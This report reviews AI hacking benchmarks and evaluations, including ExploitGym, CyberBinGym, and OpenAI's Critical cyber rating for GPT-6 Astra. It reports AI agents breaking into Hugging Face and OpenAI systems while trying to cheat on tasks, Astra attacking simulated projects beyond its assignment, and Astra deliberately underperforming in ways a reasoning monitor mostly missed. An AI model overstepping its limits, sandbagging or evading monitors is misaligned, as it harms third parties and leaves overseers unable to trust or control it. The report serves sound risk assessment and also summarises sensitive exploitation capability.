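Mythos Preview captured 226 secrets but did not use the intended flaw for 69 of them. In the runs that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. Less often, it decided the intended flaw was unexploitable and searched the rest of the program, in a few cases by running its own automated tests.

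In these runs, the agent was supposed to exploit a supplied flaw but instead found and exploited another. The 17% success rate therefore excludes attacks that required both finding and exploiting a flaw.

The agent did have some help, since the description and the trigger had already led it to a weak part of the program. The other flaws may not have been new, because the test uses old versions of software, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may already have known about flaws in them.

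The size of Mythos Preview's lead also depends on which attacks are counted. It had 31% more successes than GPT-5.5 but only 8% more captures. Captures better reflect what an attacker could do, because an attacker can use any flaw that works. A defender who wants to know whether a particular flaw is dangerous needs the stricter count, successes.

The agents had also departed from their instructions. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, by a researcher who studied ExploitGym for Epoch AI, explains that triggering the supplied flaw and then getting in by another route does not count. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models strayed much further from their task in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym run.

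### With defences switched on

Wang and colleagues then switched on standard defences and had each model retry the flaws it had already exploited. The defences for ordinary programs and V8 included unpredictable memory locations, and V8's also included its sandbox. The researchers made the kernel's location in memory unpredictable too, and restricted a feature that lets ordinary users reach more of its code.

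| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

The other four models had 38 successes between them without defences and none with defences on.

Mythos Preview kept 45% of its V8 successes and GPT-5.5 kept 11%. This fits the ExploitBench results, where Mythos Preview often got past the V8 sandbox and GPT-5.5 almost never did. ExploitGym also leaves out the browser's outer sandbox.

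The fall from 157 to 45 probably overstates the effect of the defences, because a model that exploits a flaw once may fail on a second try even if nothing has changed. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the same tasks with defences off to measure how often this happens.

On the other hand, 45 probably underestimates how many flaws Mythos Preview could exploit in the full test with defences on. It had no chance to retry the 741 flaws it had failed to exploit, and it might have exploited a few of them on a second attempt. Dividing 45 by 898 therefore gives a minimum of 5%, not a success rate for the defended test.

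### How many of the flaws are exploitable?

A perfect score on ExploitGym is probably impossible. Wang and colleagues told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60% to 70% of the flaws allowed an attacker to run code with defences off. Epoch AI took 65%, or about 584 flaws, as the maximum score. On that basis, Mythos Preview exploited 27% of the exploitable flaws in two hours and GPT-5.5 exploited 21%.

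The estimate matters to anyone who uses the test to set a capability threshold. If the true maximum is 65%, no model could cross an 80% threshold, however dangerous it became.

Successful runs give only a lower bound on the maximum. In the May study, at least one model exploited 239 of the flaws, or 27% of the total. OpenAI has since reported 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, so the maximum is probably at least that high. That score isn't directly comparable with the May results, because OpenAI ran Astra without even the six-hour limit. Machine Heart reports about 26% for GPT-5.5, nearly twice the 13% that Wang and colleagues measured, which also suggests that the set-up strongly affects scores.

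The share of exploitable flaws probably varies within the test too. The kernel flaws from Google's programme already had working exploits, so failures on them reflect the limits of the models or the test conditions. Crashes found by automated testing are less certain to be exploitable. In V8, the models did better on flaws that people had reported, which tend to be more serious.

With defences on, the maximum is even lower, and nobody has published an estimate of it. Some flaws that Mythos Preview could no longer exploit may be impossible for any attacker to exploit.

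## Turning security updates into exploits

When a developer publishes a fix for a flaw, attackers can compare the old and new versions to learn where the flaw was. ExploitGym gave agents a description of each flaw and a way to trigger it, but an attacker studying a new update often has neither. CyberBinGym, the November 2026 test by Wijayadi and colleagues, puts agents in the attacker's position using 100 flaws that developers have already fixed. The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, identified far more flaws than it exploited.

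### Why a fix helps attackers

Comparing versions, which specialists call patch diffing, is an old technique. In 2008, Brumley, who later co-wrote ExploitBench, published a paper with colleagues arguing that software could automatically generate some exploits from patches. The attack works only on people who have not installed the fix, but there are usually many of them. Almost two months after researchers disclosed a serious flaw in encryption software in 2014, 3% of the secure sites among the million most popular websites were still vulnerable, according to Wijayadi and colleagues. Companies often test an update before installing it in case it crashes their systems, and many updates require downtime, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

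With open-source software, attackers can study a security fix before users can install it. Mozilla adds security fixes to Firefox's public code before it releases the version that contains them. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it describes them as ordinary improvements, but anyone can read the code.

Attackers used to need time as well. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, a study by Anthropic (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch for the flaw it used. It also cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 known flaws. If a model can do the same work in hours, an organisation that installs updates within two weeks is no longer quick enough.

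### How well agents did on CyberBinGym

The 100 flaws come from 53 open-source projects, including software for images, documents, networking and encryption. Wijayadi and colleagues compiled the flawed and repaired versions of each program, then removed the names and labels that help people read the code. Commercial software is usually distributed in this form. The fix was also hard to spot because the two versions often differed in many other ways. In a typical task, about 1,000 lines of source code had changed across some 30 files.

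The agents could run both versions and inspect them as they ran, but could not search the web. They then attacked a separate copy of the flawed program to capture a secret. The researchers checked the record of each successful run and rejected any secret the agent had obtained without exploiting a flaw. Each model worked in its developer's coding tool and had one run per task.

| Model | Recovered the flaw | Completed an exploit | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
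|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | $28 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | $15 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | $38 | 5.8 hours |

GPT-5.6 completed more than three times as many exploits as Opus 5. The two models were almost equally good at recovering flaws, so that ability can't explain the difference. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. GPT-5.6 alone completed exploits for 16 tasks, Opus 5 alone for two, and both models for four. If they were equally good at exploitation, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 2 would occur only about 0.1% of the time.

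Opus 5 cost less per task than GPT-5.6, but it succeeded so rarely that each exploit cost about $250, compared with about $140 for GPT-5.6, including failed runs. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, made the most model calls and took the longest, but produced no exploits.

CyberBinGym scores recovery and exploitation separately, and GPT-5.6 completed exploits in two tasks without recovering the target flaw. Excluding those two, it completed exploits in 18 of the 88 tasks where it had recovered the flaw, about one in five.

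All three models came before GPT-6 Astra, which showed a sharp increase in hacking ability, according to Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In November, a system using the later GPT-6 Cyber identified 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and exploited 948 of them (55%), according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). CyberBinGym's 20% is probably already out of date, though the 55% is not comparable with it because the newer system searched for flaws itself instead of studying patches.

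### Were the other tasks impossible?

Some of the 100 flaws may allow nothing more than a crash. To separate impossible tasks from failures by the agents, Wijayadi and colleagues looked at the 22 tasks where at least one agent had built an exploit. Even on these, GPT-5.6 stopped at a crash on 2 tasks, Opus 5 on 13 and Kimi K3 on 17.

Opus 5 and Kimi K3 often stopped after causing the right kind of crash in a program that another agent exploited, sometimes through a different flaw. Impossible tasks therefore can't explain why they went no further.

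The check is much less informative about GPT-5.6, because its own successes account for 20 of the 22 tasks known to be exploitable. Nobody knows how many of the other 78 are exploitable, so GPT-5.6's success rate on exploitable tasks could be anywhere from 20%, if all of them are, to 91%, if none are.

Some kinds of flaw were easy for GPT-5.6 to recover but hard to exploit. In the 40 tasks where the program read or wrote outside the intended block of memory, the model recovered 37 flaws but completed only 4 exploits. By comparison, in the 15 tasks where the original flaw made the program use an invalid memory address, the model recovered 13 flaws and completed 8 exploits.

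Tasks that looked harder to analyse were not harder to exploit. Wijayadi and colleagues rated each task on how complex the program and the fix were and how hard the flaw was to reach and trigger. GPT-5.6's recovery rate fell from 95% in the easiest group to 85% in the hardest, while its exploit rate rose from 15% to 27.5%. They suggest that larger programs may give an attacker more to work with after a crash. But GPT-5.6 exploited only three of the 20 tasks in the easiest group, so the rise could be due to chance.

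### How the agents used the updates

An agent that receives an update may not use it to build its exploit. The two programs might just give it more code to search. Wijayadi and colleagues therefore examined the records of all 26 successful runs to see what part the update had played.

In 17 runs, a difference between the two versions pointed the agent to the flaw it exploited. In seven, the update influenced the agent's search without revealing the flaw it exploited, and in the remaining two the update's role was unclear. GPT-5.6 assigned these labels, including those for its own 20 runs, so they are less reliable than labels from independent experts would be.

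In four of the seven runs with an indirect influence, GPT-5.6 decided that the flaw it had recovered was not useful for an attack, then found and exploited another. Giving up on a real flaw is sometimes good planning. On some tasks, Kimi K3 instead spent its effort on parts of the program that an attacker's input could never reach.

When Wijayadi and colleagues repeated 50 tasks with a description of each flaw, the descriptions helped the agents surprisingly little. Kimi K3's recoveries rose from 32 to 35 and its exploits from zero to one, but GPT-5.6's recoveries fell from 45 to 43 and its exploits from 12 to 10. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Descriptions had helped GPT-4 greatly in the 2024 study by Fang and colleagues, but GPT-4 had no repaired version to compare. For GPT-5.6, the update seems to have made a written description largely unnecessary.

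### Reasoning, patches and repeated tries

Wijayadi and colleagues ran three more experiments, each on only 20 tasks, varying how much GPT-5.6 reasoned, whether it had the repaired program, and how many tries it got.

| Change | Recovered the flaw | Completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| From no reasoning to maximum reasoning | 30% → 90% | 0% → 25% |
| From the flawed program alone to both versions | 55% → 90% | 10% → 25% |
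| From one try to the best of three | 68.3% → 90% | 11.7% → 25% |

Each change increased both rates but also widened the gap between them in percentage points. With more reasoning, for example, the gap grew from 30 points to 65.

Maximum reasoning tripled the number of flaws GPT-5.6 recovered, from 6 to 18, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. It also raised the average cost per task from about $2 to $31, and the cost per recovered flaw from about $8 without reasoning to $35.

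The rise from zero exploits to five is less certain. If reasoning made no difference to exploitation, the five tasks whose results differed between settings would all favour the same setting about 6% of the time. The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning matters more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 completed five exploits and recovered 18 flaws. At that ratio, six recoveries would produce no exploits about 14% of the time. Some of the runs without reasoning also lost time to problems with their tools.

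Giving the agent the repaired program raised recoveries from 11 to 18 and exploits from 2 to 5. The repaired program shows the agent which code changed. It also lets the agent check whether an input triggers the intended flaw, because that input should not make the repaired version fail. This feedback mostly helps the agent trigger the flaw, but it doesn't show the agent how to turn a crash into control of the program.

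Much of the increase in exploits could have come from finding more flaws. GPT-5.6 recovered 11 flaws and completed two exploits without the repaired program, compared with 18 flaws and five exploits with it. At the first ratio, 18 recovered flaws would have led to about three exploits, so only about two of the five need another explanation.

### Were the repeated tries independent?

Three tries raised the recovery rate from 68.3% to 90% and the exploit rate from 11.7% to 25%. If every task were equally difficult and each try were independent, the pass@k formula would predict higher rates:

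- recovery: 1 − (1 − 0.683)³ ≈ 97%
- exploits: 1 − (1 − 0.117)³ ≈ 31%

Both results fell short, which suggests that the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-5.6 solved some tasks repeatedly and kept failing on others. But with only 20 tasks, each shortfall is little more than one task. Spreading the same number of successes at random across the tasks would produce a shortfall at least this large about one time in ten.

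The published averages for one, two and three tries also reveal how often GPT-5.6 succeeded on each task.

| Successful tries | Tasks: recovered the flaw | Tasks: completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 9 | 0 |
| Two | 5 | 2 |
| One | 4 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 15 |

GPT-5.6 recovered nine of the flaws in all three tries. It completed at least one exploit on five tasks, succeeding in 7 of the 15 tries on those tasks. All five count as successes under best-of-three scoring, but none do under pass^3, which requires all three tries to succeed.

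The 15 tasks without an exploit may be impossible, or GPT-5.6 may succeed on them only occasionally. A model with a 10% chance on each try would fail three times in a row about 73% of the time, so three tries cannot distinguish the two explanations.

This experiment also casts doubt on the size of the other effects. If all three experiments used the same 20 tasks, the run with maximum reasoning and both programs was unusually good. It recovered 18 flaws and completed five exploits, while the average run recovered about 14 and completed about two. If that run had matched the average, adding the repaired program would have brought only about three more recoveries and hardly any more exploits.

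### Why fewer exploits survived the defences

Wijayadi and colleagues took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited, rebuilt them with standard defences switched on, and had the agent attempt each one again. It recovered 15 of the flaws but completed only two exploits. In one of the failures, a defence stopped the program as soon as it detected that the agent had corrupted protected memory. The flaw still caused a crash, but the agent couldn't use it to take control.

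As in ExploitGym, some of the fall probably reflects inconsistency between runs. In the experiment with three tries, GPT-5.6 repeated a successful exploit on another try at the same task only about 29% of the time. At that rate, it would have repeated about six of the 20 exploits even with the defences off. Inconsistency could therefore account for most of the fall, although the 29% estimate is very rough because it is based on seven successes. The defences probably still had some effect, since at that rate the model would have only about a 5% chance of repeating two or fewer of the 20 exploits.

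The flaws in CyberBinGym are historical, so GPT-5.6 may have seen some of them in training. Wijayadi and colleagues saw no sign of this in the runs they inspected, though memorisation can be hard to detect from a record of a run. Stripping the programs made memorised source code less useful. Memorisation would also probably help more with recovering a flaw than with building an exploit for a newly compiled program.

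### Anthropic's tests on Firefox and Windows patches

Xiao and colleagues tested trigger writing and exploit writing separately on 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The agents received the source code changes, the severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. Six Claude models each had three tries per patch to write a trigger. The researchers then gave the models triggers that had worked, with three tries to turn each one into an exploit.

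They also tested the models on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, for which no source code was available. Microsoft released these patches after the models' knowledge cutoffs. A successful exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the computer.

| Test and model | Triggered the flaw | Completed an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 | 8 |
| Firefox, Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 2 |
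| Windows, Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 | 8 |
| Windows, Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 of 21 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 triggered almost as many flaws as Mythos Preview but exploited far fewer. Similarly, Opus 5 recovered almost as many flaws as GPT-5.6 in CyberBinGym. In several attempts on Windows, Opus 4.8 came close to a complete exploit. It gained read and write access to protected memory and found where the kernel stored its data, but could not combine these into an attack.

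Mythos Preview was also more consistent. Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 tries at triggering each of the 18 Firefox flaws. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the flaws on every try, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so with only one.

Exploits took longer and cost more than triggers. On Firefox, Mythos Preview wrote its first trigger in about 12 minutes and its first exploit in just under an hour, and completed all eight exploits in about 12 hours. On Windows, its 18 triggers cost roughly $2,200 in total (about $120 each), and its eight exploits cost $15,700 (almost $2,000 each).

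Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release the Firefox fixes after publishing them in its code. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of the Windows computers it manages, and it doesn't force them to restart until day 11. Xiao and colleagues suggest that "N-hour" is now a better name for known flaws than "N-day".

Those times don't cover a whole attack. The Firefox exploits ran against the JavaScript engine alone, as in Anthropic's original Firefox comparison, so they did not have to escape the browser's sandbox. The researchers had also selected the security patches in advance, while an attacker watching Mozilla's code would have to pick them out from many ordinary changes.

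The results make exploitability ratings, a common way to prioritise patches, look less dependable. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those, and fully exploited one in Microsoft's lowest category, "Exploitation Unlikely". Microsoft bases its ratings on what human researchers can do, so organisations that delay patches for low-rated flaws may need to reconsider.

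### An open-weight model against the full browser

Anthropic could keep the models it tested behind its own safeguards. GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. In August, Z.ai delayed the model's public release by two weeks to strengthen safeguards because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

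Researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 the task that Anthropic's tests had left out. The model had to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor doing anything beyond opening the page (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The agent chose the flaws itself. It had simple tools and the information that was public on the day of each Firefox release. KIberblick reports that the agent was initially told to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then worked without further help.

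GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The agent had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

The $1,000 figure excludes the cost of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker might not need all that preparation, but $1,000 is probably too low for someone starting from scratch. The six-out-of-six result refers to releases rather than attempts, so some attempts may have failed.

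The six successes are not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined a flaw from a published fix with the same unpublished flaw, which let the agent get past Firefox's normal protections. Ament and colleagues reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Until then, an agent with a way past those protections could pair it with new flaws as Mozilla published the fixes. Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them as well.

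Even so, the result is surprising. Barry reports in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* that GLM 5.3 matches the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on an index of hacking tests. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 rarely managed to exploit even Firefox's engine on its own.

The difference in budget may explain much of this. Anthropic spent about $11 per attempt on Opus 4.6, while each successful attack by GLM 5.3 cost roughly 100 times as much. GLM 5.3 could also choose among the fixes waiting for release, and it needed only one useful combination of flaws for each version. A model can therefore exploit few of the flaws in a fixed set and still have a high chance of compromising a particular program.

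### What this means for thresholds and for defenders

The exploit condition for OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires zero-days, but the High level does not, so a model that automatically turns updates into attacks on real software could count towards High. GLM 5.3's attacks on the most recent Firefox releases are hard to classify this way, because they used one flaw that Mozilla had published a fix for and one that it hadn't. They also fall well short of the range of systems that Critical requires, since all six successes were against Firefox and the attempts on Chrome failed.

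Companies' safeguards for these levels mostly work by controlling access, but Z.ai can't withdraw GLM 5.3 from someone who has downloaded it or see what that person does with it. Refusals would not have helped here either. Ament and colleagues set off no safeguards when they used GLM 5.3 through several providers, including Z.ai, although they had described the task as a security exercise.

Software developers can shorten the dangerous period. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for release, and publishing fixes separately if an attacker could combine the flaws. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM 5.3 needed less than two days to develop an exploit.

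Xiao and colleagues argue that a more durable approach would be to reduce the number of flaws, for example by rewriting important software in programming languages that prevent many memory errors, or to add defences that block whole classes of exploit. This matters most for industrial control systems and medical devices, many of which can install updates only during fixed maintenance periods, however quickly the developer releases them.

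## OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for hacking, the first it had given any of its models. The best evidence came from tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, then built working attacks on both without expert guidance. But OpenAI has described only two such attacks, and an outside evaluator saw none succeed against fully hardened targets.

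### From first warning to release

OpenAI gave its first public warning on 7 August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that expert assessments and a few days of test results had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High.

OpenAI tightened its controls at once and kept testing. On 1 September, it said it believed Astra met the threshold. On 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, it released the model to a limited set of organisations and said paying ChatGPT users and developers would get it within days.

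A model is rated Critical if it meets either of two conditions, and OpenAI does not say which one Astra met. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary from the day of release, closely follows the exploit condition, which concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems. Most of OpenAI's tests also relate to that condition.

### A perfect score and the problem of memory

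Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort the company tried.

OpenAI allowed five attempts per flaw and gave full credit if any of them ended with Astra running its own code. The score therefore doesn't show how often individual attempts succeeded. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, Astra would have had an even chance of getting full credit on all 41 flaws.

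OpenAI also thinks memory may have inflated the result, because the flaws are old and public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw in the same engine and used it to run its own code. Gooding calls this "weaker evidence of solving an unfamiliar problem" in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an analysis for the security company Socket.

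The trick worked because the test uses old versions of V8. Remembering old flaws helps an attacker against people who have not updated their software, but not against a current version in which developers have fixed those flaws. If Astra earned some of its credit through other flaws, its perfect score also does not prove that all 41 flaws are exploitable.

To reduce the effect of memorized flaws, OpenAI also tested Astra on newer flaws and on unpublished software. The test on unpublished software, SRE-Bench, has 262 tasks built from 19 private programs. The agent has to work out what each program does without its source code, a skill that attackers need for much commercial software. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on one try, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory of old flaws can't be the only reason for its lead, though SRE-Bench does not test exploitation.

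### Twenty recent flaws

To test exploitation on newer flaws, OpenAI collected 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. The agent had to exploit each one to run its own code in V8 and official Chrome releases.

OpenAI gives Astra's score as 39.0% in its launch announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the 300-turn limit and 11.5% with looser limits. Astra's score is about seven times the first figure and 3.4 times the second, which is the fairest published comparison. OpenAI doesn't say whether it also loosened the limits for Astra, but Astra wrote far less text and was probably less likely to reach them.

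An appendix to the system card, dated 22 September, gives Astra's score on this test as 31.5%, without explaining the change. At that rate, Astra succeeded about 2.7 times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is still a large lead, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

These scores seem to be averages over repeated attempts. A count of exploited flaws out of 20 would be a multiple of 5%, but the published scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which would fit ten attempts per flaw. If Astra had ten attempts at each flaw, it succeeded in 78 of 200 and must have exploited at least eight different flaws. An attacker using Astra with ten tries per flaw could exploit more than 39% of the flaws, unless Astra always succeeded on some and always failed on the rest.

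The drop from 100% to 39.0% can't all be attributed to memory, because ExploitBench counted the best of five attempts and gave partial credit, and the newer test used official Chrome releases. OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow an attacker to run code at all.

While working on the 20 supplied flaws, Astra also discovered two zero-days, which it could not have remembered, and used them in its attacks.

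SEC-Bench Pro suggests that Astra improved much less at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. On this test, agents have to write triggers for 183 flaws in V8 and Firefox's JavaScript engine. Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%. The two tests use different flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol's triggering score left less room for improvement, but the pattern resembles that of recent Claude models, which differ mainly in how well they exploit flaws.

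### ExploitGym under different conditions

Astra exploited 42.4% of the flaws in ExploitGym, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 30.3%. The comparison is fair because OpenAI tested both models under the same conditions. It used a newer version of ExploitGym with 869 flaws, kept the agents offline, and limited how much text they could produce but not how long they could run.

Comparisons with other models are less reliable. Claude Mythos Preview scored 17% in May on a version of the benchmark with 898 flaws and a two-hour limit. OpenAI lists 30.4% for the later Claude Mythos 5.1, but it mentions lifting the time limit only for its own models. It says the limit makes little difference to its models because they work quickly.

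If Epoch AI is right that about 65% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra exploited roughly two-thirds of those. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by July OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once on 700 of the original 898 tasks, or 78%. That is higher than Epoch AI's estimate, but some of the answers may have come from other flaws or from cheating, because OpenAI's grading software checked only whether the agent had the secret.

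### Attacks on unknown flaws

OpenAI ran two kinds of test in which Astra had to find the flaw itself, as the exploit condition requires.

The first, Sandbox Bench, has 22 targets modelled on software that OpenAI uses internally, including some that helps isolate its agents. The agent receives the source code but no description of a flaw, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra succeeded on 10 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Other layers of protection surround this software, so OpenAI does not rely on it alone for its security.

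For the second kind of test, OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on widely used, hardened software. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and web access, and could divide the work among up to 64 subagents (helper agents it directs).

Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran its own code on the computer after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and used one to gain full control of the computer within 12 hours.

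These results are much closer to the threshold than any benchmark score, but they don't give a success rate. OpenAI mentions "several" such tests and describes two. The results show that Astra can do this, but not that it does so reliably, because we don't know how many other tests OpenAI ran or how often Astra failed.

### Does Irregular disagree?

The security lab Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and published its own report. In its main test, FrontierCyber, models try to attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

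| Irregular's predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the predictions were a poor guide to how hard the challenges were for the models. The Elite group has only seven challenges. If Astra had a 39% chance of solving each one, as it did with Hard challenges, it would fail all seven about 3% of the time, which suggests that the Elite challenges are harder. But with a 10% chance on each, it would fail all seven about 48% of the time, so a modest ability to solve them could easily have gone unnoticed.

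Astra's successes included zero-days in a widely used database and on an up-to-date phone. It also took over a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox around it. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets".

OpenAI, by contrast, reports successful attacks on an official browser release and a hardened operating system. Both accounts can be true, because neither organisation names all its targets and their reports don't show that they attacked the same software in the same configuration.

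The word "hardened" explains part of the difference. OpenAI's threshold requires hardened systems, and Irregular's stricter phrase, "fully hardened", has no published definition. But most people would call an official browser release with its sandbox on fully hardened, so wording alone probably doesn't account for the difference. Effort may matter more. OpenAI let Astra work for up to 41 hours with web access and many subagents, while Irregular kept its tests off the public internet.

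Irregular would contradict OpenAI's findings only if it tested Astra on the same two targets with a similar budget and Astra failed. Its existing result is better evidence that Astra has limited success against strong defences than that OpenAI was wrong about its two successes.

### How the evidence fits the threshold

| Words in the exploit condition | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
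| "identify", "zero-day" | Unknown flaws in V8, a browser and an operating system | Very little |
| "functional" exploits | Control of the computer in both expert-led tests | How often Astra fails |
| "all severity levels" | The 20 recent V8 flaws were all high severity | What the phrase requires |
| "many" critical systems | Two expert-led successes, 10 in Sandbox Bench, and others in Irregular's tests | How many of these targets were both hardened and critical |
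| "hardened" | An official browser release and a hardened operating system | Why Irregular saw no success on fully hardened targets |
| "without human intervention" | Experts gave no help with the research | Whether moving Astra to the correct browser version counts as intervention |

The evidence is weakest for "many". Two hardened targets are not many, and the model's other successes were against software with fewer defences or with defences that OpenAI and Irregular do not fully describe. But a browser and an operating system are difficult targets, and a model that can attack both unaided can probably attack others. OpenAI also treats its test results as a lower bound on the model's ability. The rating is therefore reasonable, though a strict reader could say OpenAI inferred "many" instead of demonstrating it.

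There is also some evidence for the attack condition, which concerns planning and carrying out a whole attack. In Irregular's ten long attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their scores for avoiding detection were nearly the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that Astra had broken into a simulated company network that had no planted route in.

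OpenAI's next decision, on 22 September, was to rate GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, High but not Critical, which helps to show where it sets the Critical threshold.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | GPT-6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | 81.7% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 22.1% |
| 20 recent V8 flaws | 39.0%, later 31.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Sandbox Bench | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

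OpenAI did not rate GPT-6 Sol Critical, even though the model scored 81.7% on ExploitBench. Sol and Astra differ most on tests that use recent and unknown flaws, so those tests are probably a better guide to OpenAI's decision about Astra. However, OpenAI has not published a score that separates Critical from Sol's level.

Astra was also below High for AI self-improvement. It solved 78% of a set of real debugging problems from OpenAI's research, which was below the company's warning level. A model can therefore reach Critical, OpenAI's highest level, for hacking without reaching High for AI self-improvement. The levels in the two categories don't share a common scale, but the result supports the view that a model's ability to exploit flaws is weak evidence that it could replace researchers.

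Any of these scores could be too low if Astra held back. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of its deliberate mistakes. Holding back can't produce a working exploit, so it doesn't weaken the case for the Critical rating. It matters more for ratings below a threshold, such as Astra's for AI self-improvement.

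### Misuse and unauthorised action

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym run in July 2026 also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and Astra was not involved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that the agents coordinated over several days. OpenAI says the main cause was agents trying to cheat on tasks they could not solve.

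The break-in involved no malicious user, which is why OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cover a model's unauthorised actions as well as misuse. The agents were in an internal test with many of the safeguards on released models turned off. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

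OpenAI then built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Across the versions OpenAI has reported, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 48% to 60% of runs without safeguards, and Astra never tried.

Gooding describes a less reassuring result from a different AISI simulation. Astra attacked simulated open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Astra often identified its environment as a possible simulation, so its behaviour in real systems might differ.

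### What the rating changed

OpenAI delayed some work because of the break-in and some because of Astra's abilities. After the break-in, it paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On 7 August, it paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet its new security rules. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until their environment was more secure, and restarted the largest on 28 August.

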